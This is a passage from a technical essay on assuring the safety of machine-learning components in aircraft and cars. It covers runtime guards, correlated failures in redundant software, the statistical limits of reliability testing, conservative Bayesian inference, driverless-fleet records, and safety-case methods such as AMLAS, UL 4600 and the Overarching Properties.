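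The model must list everything that could happen, but not how likely each outcome is. Shields are therefore practical for small problems but hard to build for large ones, since a system with ten variables of ten values each has 10 billion states. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because an agent that never experienced an overflow may not have learned to avoid one.

These methods need different amounts of knowledge:

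| Method | What engineers must know about the dynamics | What the system must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on a command | Nothing | Nothing |
| Switch to a simple controller | How far things can go wrong before recovery takes effect | The quantities that define the recoverable set |
| Control barrier function | How every action changes the margin | Those in the margin, accurately and continuously |
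| Shield | Every state that could follow each action | Which state of the model the system is in |

The last three all fail if the system is wrong about its state. Engineers can bound the error when a conventional sensor measures the state, but when a learned component estimates it, the guard acts on the component's mistakes.

### Copies that fail together

Redundancy is the other classic way to tolerate an unreliable part. An aircraft can carry three flight computers and follow any two that agree. If each were wrong on 1 input in 10,000, independently of the others, two would be wrong together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. Hardware failures caused by wear are often roughly independent, but software doesn't wear out, and three copies of one program make the same mistake at the same time. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write programs from the same specification,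 in the hope that their mistakes will differ.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, without discussing their work with one another, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. All 27 then ran on a million more cases, and their outputs were compared with those of a well-tested 28th program.

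Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst were right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the chance of eight programs failing on the same input anywhere in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1 input in 100, a higher rate than any of them had. Knight and Leveson rejected independence "at the 99% confidence level", as quoted by the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle.

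In their questionnaires, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest. This suggests that people who work separately still make mistakes on the same parts because those parts are harder than others.

Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it incorrectly. The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional teams. The narrower conclusion, that one cannot simply multiply the versions' failure rates, has held up better. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities that life-critical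 systems need.

Diversity can still be worth having. *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, says the benefit depends mainly on how strongly the failures correlate, and cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which back-up systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. It also matters what the system does when the versions disagree, and it does not always have to decide which one is right. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, because the crew could land without it. Swedish railways ran two programs for signalling and turned the signals red on any difference.

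Extra versions of a learned component are easy to produce, since a team can train a second network over a weekend, but as with ensembles, shared training data can lead to shared mistakes. Easier code generation has also revived N-version programming for ordinary software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people now use large language models to write many implementations of one specification. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

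### The landing aid's budget with a shared failure

The landing aid's original budget allowed the component to be wrong in 1 approach in 10,000, on the assumption that the monitor's failures had nothing to do with the component's. Now suppose that 1% of the component's errors also blind the monitor, as a fogged lens might. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

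Dangerous guidance then goes uncorrected at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 0.011 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This is about eleven times the target of 10⁻⁹. Improving the monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught every error it doesn't share with the component, the shared errors alone would keep the rate at 10⁻⁸. The team has to either reduce the number of shared errors, for example by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, or make the component's error rate eleven times lower.

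The shared fraction is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, the team would need to observe about 3,000 independent component errors with no shared failure among them. At one error per 10,000 approaches, that would take about 30 million approaches. In practice, the team has to support the claim mostly with an engineering argument about what the two parts share, such as power, lenses, training data and weather.

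### The case for putting the assurance in the guards

Bloomfield and Rushby have made the fullest case for building assurance around guards. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they start from the premise that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, more testing or better training can't bring a network up to that standard, and the system has to be safe without relying on the network. They propose defence in depth, a hierarchy of progressively simpler systems in which each guards the more complex one above it.

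The pattern comes from nuclear power, where a limitation system steps in between normal control and emergency shutdown. Guards can be simple. Bloomfield and Rushby note that operators can keep a reactor safe with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. A guard makes most sense when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, planning an efficient delivery route for a drone is difficult, but checking that the drone is inside its permitted area takes a few comparisons.

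*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) presents a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and urges developers to pursue the second. The argument is persuasive for controllers, planners and optimisers, and the record of ground-collision avoidance supports it.

### When perception is the function

The case is much weaker for perception. Goodloe points out that a run-time monitor, like a test or a proof, needs a checkable specification. A program can check whether an autopilot has stayed inside a geofence, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a bird. The braking filter has the same weakness because it takes the distance to the obstacle as given. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the filter calculates a large margin and allows full speed.

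In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an autonomous vehicle builds its model of the world with learned perception, whose accuracy nobody can assure. They distinguish assuredly guarded systems from unassuredly guarded ones, and their 2025 paper concedes that a guard for perception may itself have to use AI. They want research on AI-based checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check. Such checkers would be much less simple and less fully verified than a conventional guard, which again raises the question of how to check the checker.

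A guard can sometimes use a simpler test. A car's guard doesn't need to identify an object as a pedestrian if radar can detect something solid 40 metres ahead. The drawback is false alarms, and braking hard for a drifting plastic bag on a motorway is itself a hazard.

Ground-collision avoidance can't protect a landing, because the aircraft is meant to approach the ground. To catch the aircraft lining up with the parallel taxiway, a guard for the landing aid needs a source of position that still works when satellite navigation has failed. Inertial navigation, which tracks position by adding up measured accelerations, keeps working but drifts. If it drifts by up to 30 metres a minute and the taxiway is 200 metres from the runway, it can tell the two apart for about three minutes after the last satellite fix. That is long enough if satellite navigation fails during the approach, but not if it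 failed an hour earlier. The team could restrict the aid to those three minutes, when a conventional guard would be available. If the aid is used outside them, the safety argument depends on the network, on other learned components or on the crew.

### The crew as the last layer

ASTM allows a human to be the recovery function, and most proposals for learned components in vehicles rely on a human somewhere in the design. People are good at handling situations that nobody planned for, but much worse at taking over suddenly from a machine that is nearly always right.

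A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would see a real error from the landing aid about once in 33 years. If the monitor also rejects 2% of good approaches, the same pilot gets six false alarms a year, or about 200 for every real error. Simulator training can provide some of the missing practice in handling real errors, though pilots expect faults in a simulator.

Time is the other constraint. On a normal approach at 65 m/s, the aircraft descends 3.4 metres a second. If the crew need eight seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and begin to climb, the aircraft sinks 27 metres in that time. After an alarm at 60 metres, it would still be about 33 metres up, but after an alarm at 30 metres it would have only about 3 metres left. Below some height, the recovery therefore has to be automatic, and the crew can't count as a layer of protection.

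The crew are also not independent of the equipment, because the fog that misleads the camera and the monitor hides the runway from the pilots too. If the pilots miss 1 in 10 of the errors that the monitor misses, instead of 1 in 100, the rate of uncorrected wrong guidance rises to about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, a hundred times the target. A designer who adds a human to an architecture should therefore check what the human can see that the machine can't when such an error occurs.

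*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (FAA, June 2026) reviews run-time assurance and contingency management among other ways of reducing the risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and it singles out human-AI interaction and real-time monitoring for further research. The work ended in September 2024, so it doesn't reflect the latest European drafts, but both research problems remain.

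Designers also lack an agreed measure of how much protection a guard provides. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, write that run-time monitoring, formal methods and testing have all had some effect, but that their success is hard to assess. They propose a concept called assurance efficacy to address this. Until engineers agree on such a measure, figures like the monitor's 1 miss in 1,000 have to come from tests of each system.

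## Testing: how much reliability can be demonstrated

Claiming that the landing network is wrong in at most 1 approach in 10,000, or that its monitor misses at most 1 error in 1,000, requires counting failures. Counting works well for moderate targets like the network's, but no realistic test budget is large enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

### Three divided by the rate

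Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants *n* to be so large that a component exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to US road deaths.

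| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed with no failures | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong in at most 1 approach in 10,000 | 30,000 approaches | 60 days at an airport with 500 equipped landings a day |
| Monitor misses at most 1 network error in 1,000 | 3,000 errors, or 30 million approaches | 164 years at the same airport |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night |
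| At most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years for 1,000 aircraft that never land |

If the test produces one failure, the team can still make the first claim, but it needs about 47,000 approaches. With two failures it needs 63,000, and with three 78,000.

A component also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If the landing network's true error rate were 1 in 30,000 approaches, three times lower than the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 approaches without an error. For a 90% chance, its error rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

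The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each condition occurs as often in testing as in service, that the component doesn't change, and that someone notices every failure. Each assumption is harder to meet for a camera in changing weather than for a relay on a test bench.

### Why ultra-high reliability stays out of reach

Two papers from 1993 made the classical case against demonstrating ultra-high reliability by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. In their calculation, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

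*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has even odds of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. It would have even odds of lasting another billion hours only after the observer had watched it run for a billion hours without a failure.

A good development record provides only limited evidence that the next product will meet its target. Suppose a company has used the same method for 20 products and all of them met the target. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will also succeed after *n* successes at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which leaves a 1 in 22 chance that it will miss the target. Even this figure generously assumes that the company knows the first 20 succeeded.

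Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair record of an experimental program that it would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that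 finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that make few decisions are an exception. A flight-control program may respond to ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If a system handled only one input a month and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure from a system failing at exactly the target rate. Perception systems will never receive inputs so rarely, though some emergency shutdown functions may come close.

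The 10⁻⁹ target is meaningful even though nobody can test for it. Littlewood and Strigini note that it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 1 in 10 chance of one such failure in 30 years. Standards have long been inconsistent about testing for such high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating SIL 4 software, while another part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

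*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that the limit on how much reliability can be demonstrated depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, although others often credit them with one.

### What prior evidence can add

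By the time a landing aid flies, the team already has laboratory results, perhaps some proofs, and a monitor that it verified by conventional methods. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who picks a convenient one may be adding unjustified confidence.

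Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test, and the team reports that answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the team specifies more of the prior.

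When the test has no failures, the least favourable prior is easy to work out. Let *g* be the developers' goal, θ the prior confidence that they achieved it, and *p* the looser limit that they have to demonstrate. The prior puts all of θ exactly at *g*, the worst failure rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable system is most likely to survive the test. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the system meets the limit are at least

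θ/(1 − θ) × e^(*n*(*p* − *g*))

For the landing network, *p* is 1 in 10,000. With a goal of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these test lengths:

| Confidence before the test | Clean approaches needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

For road deaths, 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would reduce the required test distance from 275 million miles to about 69 million.

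A single failure changes which prior is least favourable. That prior now puts the good system at the lowest failure rate the team considers possible, because a nearly perfect system is the least likely to have produced the failure. With 90% prior confidence and a lowest possible rate of 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement from 8,300 approaches to about 54,000, which is more than the simple counting rule requires. If the team thinks the rate could be as low as 1 in 10 million, it needs about 77,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimistic claims, and this example suggests that a team could easily misjudge which assumption is cautious.

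Like the simple rule, the method assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials. It also assumes that the team can justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. Engineers may have such a record for a simple conventional monitor, but they have very little for a perception network, so a claim of 90% would mostly be opinion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) says that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on confidence before it.

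### Choosing the tests instead of waiting for them

Most landing approaches are easy, so random testing spends most of its time on cases that reveal no faults. In scenario-based testing, the team describes situations by a few parameters, such as the sun's height and the water on the runway, and tests chosen combinations. This is a good way to find faults, but to get a failure rate, the team also has to know how often each situation occurs in service.

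Importance sampling makes that correction. The team tests rare, difficult conditions more often than they occur and gives each failure a weight:

weight = frequency in service / frequency in the test

Suppose the landing network makes errors only in low sun on a wet runway, the condition from the hazard analysis. This condition occurs in 1 approach in 200, and the network gets 1 in 50 of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the team simulates 3,000 approaches, half of them in this condition, it sees about 30 errors. Each error is weighted by the condition's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, (1/200)/(1/2) = 1/100, so the estimated error rate is 30 × 0.01/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. With random sampling, the team would need about 300,000 approaches to see 30 errors.

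The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the network also gets 1 in 20,000 ordinary approaches wrong, for a reason nobody suspects. The 1,500 ordinary approaches in the test would miss this 93% of the time, and the team would report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1.5 in 10,000. Cross-entropy methods search for difficult conditions automatically. They check which cases came closest to failure and shift the next batch of tests towards them, but they can still overlook an isolated weakness.

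*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for scenario-based testing to have a firmer statistical basis, including rules for when to stop testing, estimates of the remaining risk and evidence that the simulation is faithful. I expect the evidence about the simulation to be the hardest to supply.

An error in the simulator goes straight into the claim. If the simulated glare is too weak, the network might get 1 in 200 low-sun approaches wrong in simulation but 1 in 50 in the air. The team would then report an error rate of 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and running more simulations would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. In general,

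real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate of real errors that the simulator misses

To claim 1 in 10,000, the team therefore has to show that the last term is also below 1 in 10,000. If it does so by comparing simulated approaches with real ones, it needs at least 30,000 real approaches, which the simulator was meant to avoid. The team can reduce that number with a convincing physical argument for the simulator, or by concentrating real flights in the difficult conditions. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software in 2011. Computing had become cheap enough for very long simulated tests, but the doubt was now about whether the test equipment, and whatever decides if an answer is right, could be trusted.

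### Reading a driverless fleet's record

Driverless cars produce the largest public body of operating experience with learned perception. The human benchmarks that Kalra and Paddock use are 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show that it matches the crash rate after 1.6 million clean miles and the injury rate after 3.9 million. Deaths are so rare that a clean record says little for a long time:

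| Miles without a death | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance that human drivers would also have none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 34% |
| 275 million | 3.0 | 5% |

The driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. As the first row shows, that distance would have proved little about fatal crashes even if nobody had died.

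The comparison group matters as much as the distance driven. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, of which seven were too minor for an official report. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.5 reported crashes, and they would have four or more about one time in four. The record is therefore consistent with a fleet that is as safe as human drivers, or somewhat better or worse. The test cars also had trained operators ready to take over, which a driverless service does not have.

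The human average is also a flawed benchmark. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported. The death rate they use includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. To show that it matches sober drivers, a driverless fleet might need to drive roughly 470 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. A fair comparison also has to match the roads, speeds and weather, because a service that avoids snow and motorways won't have the crashes that happen there.

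Developers sometimes report how often a human had to take over. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing a safety claim on a decline in these takeovers. The number can fall because the software improved or because operators began to trust it more.

Estimating a death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. In the mailing-list exchange of December 2025, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called this figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked a different question. Driving 100,000 cars can show afterwards whether they were safe, but an authority has to decide beforehand whether to let them on the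 road.

Operators can narrow that gap by expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work on "confidence bootstrapping", which uses safe operation so far to support a cautious prediction about the next, limited period. Under the 1993 formula, after 19 million failure-free miles, an observer with no prior opinion could be 95% confident of another 1 million, but only 50% confident of another 19 million.

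### A statistical certificate for emergency braking

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning test results into a formal certificate. First, an authority publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. Then the developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

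RoMA takes one picture, makes many random variations of it within the permitted range, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each variation. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified pictures in one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights, so both can handle networks far too large for formal proofs. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

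Levy and Perl's example is the category "pedestrian detected" in a camera system for automatic emergency braking. They set the limit at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They report no measured failure rate or sample size, and describe the case as a proof of concept that still needs validation on a real system.

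The required sample size shows why a result would be hard to produce. gRoMA takes its margin from Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence and with *n* pictures, the margin is

√(ln 100 / 2*n*)

For the margin alone to fit within 10⁻⁹, *n* must be at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million pictures a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Plain counting would need 4.6 billion failure-free trials at the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are notoriously conservative, but at this limit the bound makes certification impossible in practice. For a limit of 1 in 100, the same formula gives a minimum of 23,000 pictures, which a team could manage.

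The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is a second weak point. On such a curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, while 1,000 samples rarely reach much beyond three. If a separate pocket of failures covered 1 variation in 10,000, then 1,000 samples would miss it 90% of the time, and the fitted curve would not reflect it. The proposal describes this risk. When the scores don't fit a bell curve, developers may narrow the range of disturbances until the scores fit, provided they state which part of the original range remains uncertified. An assessor should check whether the excluded part contains the real hazard.

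The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the tools calculate a probability per disturbed picture.

More importantly, the certificate covers only pictures that the network classified correctly when undisturbed. A detector that never recognised people in wheelchairs could pass, because the procedure would leave every picture of them out of the sample. The certificate also excludes unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. It measures robustness to stated disturbances, which is useful evidence for one branch of the fault tree, but it doesn't measure the failure rate of a braking system. The first stage is probably the best part of the proposal, because it forces an authority to publish a number before the developer has a result to defend.

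### After an update

Strictly speaking, a retrained network is a new component, so its record of failure-free operation starts again at zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that only a long run without failures builds confidence in the fix. An authority can approve planned updates in advance, but that approval isn't evidence that the updated network is reliable.

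Recordings can save some of the work. The team could run the new landing network overnight on stored pictures from 30,000 approaches, as long as those pictures played no part in the retraining. This test is less convincing for a component that controls the vehicle, because its actions change what the camera sees next. If a new braking policy brakes earlier than the old one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the camera would have seen.

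The team can also carry over some confidence from the old network if it has reason to believe the new one is no worse. If it is 95% confident that the old network met the target and 90% confident that the new one is at least as good, it can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets the target. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to use this kind of partial knowledge when the vehicle or environment changes. But retraining to improve performance in one condition often makes it slightly worse in another, so the team needs separate evidence for the 90% figure.

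### Signs of a bad test claim

An assessor can find many faults in a test claim without repeating the test:

- The team reused its test data. Suppose a network fails 3 of 30,000 test approaches, the team retrains it on those three, and the second run is clean. The second run doesn't support 1 in 10,000, because the network has now learned from its own exam.
- The team counted frames as trials. At 1,000 frames per approach, 30,000 correct frames may come from only 30 approaches, which support a claim of 1 in 10.
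- The team restarted the count after each failure. A network that is wrong in 1 approach in 10,000 will eventually produce a clean run of 30,000 without any improvement, after about 190,000 approaches on average.
- Someone explained a failure away. With one failure in 30,000 approaches, the team can claim only 1 in 6,300. If it dismisses the failure as outside the operating domain, the claim returns to 1 in 10,000. The rule for excluding an approach should predate the test and remove successes as well as failures.
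- The log doesn't say what kind of failure occurred. A monitor that makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions may have missed four dangers or raised four false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious reading of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.
- The mix of conditions is wrong or unstated. In 30,000 typical approaches, only about 150 have low sun on a wet runway. Even if all 150 are clean, they support only a claim of 1 in 50 for that light, and a test flown entirely at midday supports no claim about it at all.

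## Putting the evidence together as a safety argument

When the landing aid's team applies for approval, it will have a hazard analysis, data records, perhaps some proofs, measurements of its monitor and a log of test approaches. None of these shows on its own that the aid is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The car and healthcare industries have since adopted them.

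Applicants who follow DO-178C don't have to write out the safety argument, because the industry has worked with that argument for decades. There is no agreed equivalent for learned components, so each applicant has to write one.

### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a document or result that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a reason why the argument could fail. Here is a fragment of the landing aid's case:

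| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a wet runway in low sun, the network is wrong in fewer than 1 approach in 100 |
| Evidence | A log of 300 approaches in those conditions, flown on 100 dates, with no wrong estimate |
| Argument | A network that was wrong in 1 approach in 100 would have only a 5% chance of a clean log |
| Assumption | The 300 results are independent |
| Defeater | The light on one evening may decide the result of every approach flown that evening |

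If the defeater is true, the log contains only 100 independent trials, which support a claim that the network is wrong in at most about 1 in 34 approaches in this condition. Low sun on a wet runway occurs in 1 approach in 200, so this condition alone could contribute 1 wrong approach in 6,800, more than the network's whole allowance of 1 in 10,000. The team could show that approaches on the same evening differ enough to count as independent trials, fly on more dates, or exclude the condition from the operating domain. Without a written argument, an assessor might have seen only that the network made no errors in 300 approaches.

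Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has boxes for goals, strategies and supporting evidence, while Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE) has boxes for the three elements in its name. A neat diagram in either notation can still contain bad reasoning.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of learned components into six stages with 17 activities. At the end of each stage, developers complete an argument pattern, which is a reusable GSN diagram with gaps for their product's own claims and evidence.

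| Stage | What the team does | For the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocates system safety requirements to the component | Wrong in at most 1 approach in 10,000, given the monitor and crew |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into terms that fit the model | Runway corners within a stated number of pixels |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and validates the data | Low-sun approaches to runways that are not in the training set |
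| 4. Model learning | Creates the model and tests it during development | Reasons for choosing this network, and its early results |
| 5. Verification | Checks the model against its safety requirements | Results on unseen approaches, and any proofs |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and tests it in the system | Reruns on the flight processor, and flights with the monitor |

The stages run alongside development, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the network fails when the sun is low, the team may need more data, a different model or a narrower requirement.

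Meaning is most easily lost in stage 2. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a rule that no box it draws may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. An engineer can test that rule, but a detector that never drew a box would satisfy it, so a second requirement is needed to limit missed pedestrians. Stage 2 also includes a separate check that the translated requirements still control the original hazard.

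AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top-level argument depends on the assumption that the system's engineers allocated the right safety requirements to the component, which they have to justify elsewhere. York has since added SACE, an eight-stage method for the whole system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning done before deployment, although Hawkins and colleagues expect parts of it to help with reinforcement learning.

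*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that developers have used AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. That suggests the method is practical, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are safer.

### UL 4600 and the whole product

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers the complete product throughout its life, including maintenance, software updates and the people around it. The standard lists many topics that the developer must address, though the developer may skip many of them by explaining why they are irrelevant. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no technology.

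The standard's list of topics makes it harder to overlook something. For example, a driverless-bus company that has never thought about passengers in wheelchairs should find the subject in the standard before its buses carry passengers. But a developer can address every topic badly, and two companies could both conform while accepting very different risks, so much depends on the assessor.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. They help the team find false claims after the safety case has been approved. Suppose the landing aid's case claims that the monitor rejects at most 2% of good approaches, but airline records from the first winter show 5%. The claim is then false, even if earlier tests supported it, and the team has to revise the case.

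### Three properties instead of a prescribed process

The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approval. Conventional aviation standards list objectives for the development process, such as reviewing the requirements or measuring coverage. An applicant using the Overarching Properties would instead argue that the finished product has three properties, which Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set out:

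- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need. Those needs include the ones that come from regulations and the safety assessment.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

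For the train doors, Intent fails if the requirements omit the case where a platform is shorter than the train. Correctness fails if the doors unlock while the train is moving. The forgotten service-key shortcut is an Innocuity problem because no requirement covers it.

Not having to follow a prescribed process is attractive for machine learning, where many of the usual objectives don't fit, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. The group that wrote the properties spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to add criteria for judging whether a product has them. Its case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, so in 2019 it published the properties without criteria. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, and that applicants would first have to refine them.

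Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate and point to 14 case studies, five of them involving AI. These show that engineers can write such arguments and that writing them exposes gaps. In a study of a neural network that detects peripherals, for example, writing the argument exposed difficulties in specifying the operating domain that other approaches had left implicit. The studies are weaker evidence that the arguments would pass the harder test of being accepted by an authority.

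### The FAA's runway-alignment study

The most ambitious attempt so far is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which presents Overarching Properties arguments for a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system is hypothetical, and the team assigned it DAL A, the level for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, to test the arguments on a demanding case. The draft aviation standard, ED-324, only goes up to DAL C. The team works for GE companies, and the FAA sponsored the report and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy.

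Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate perception unit. Each unit has an input filter, which should block pictures unlike the training data, and a trained network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team considered one version in which a pilot can override the autopilot and another with no human in control.

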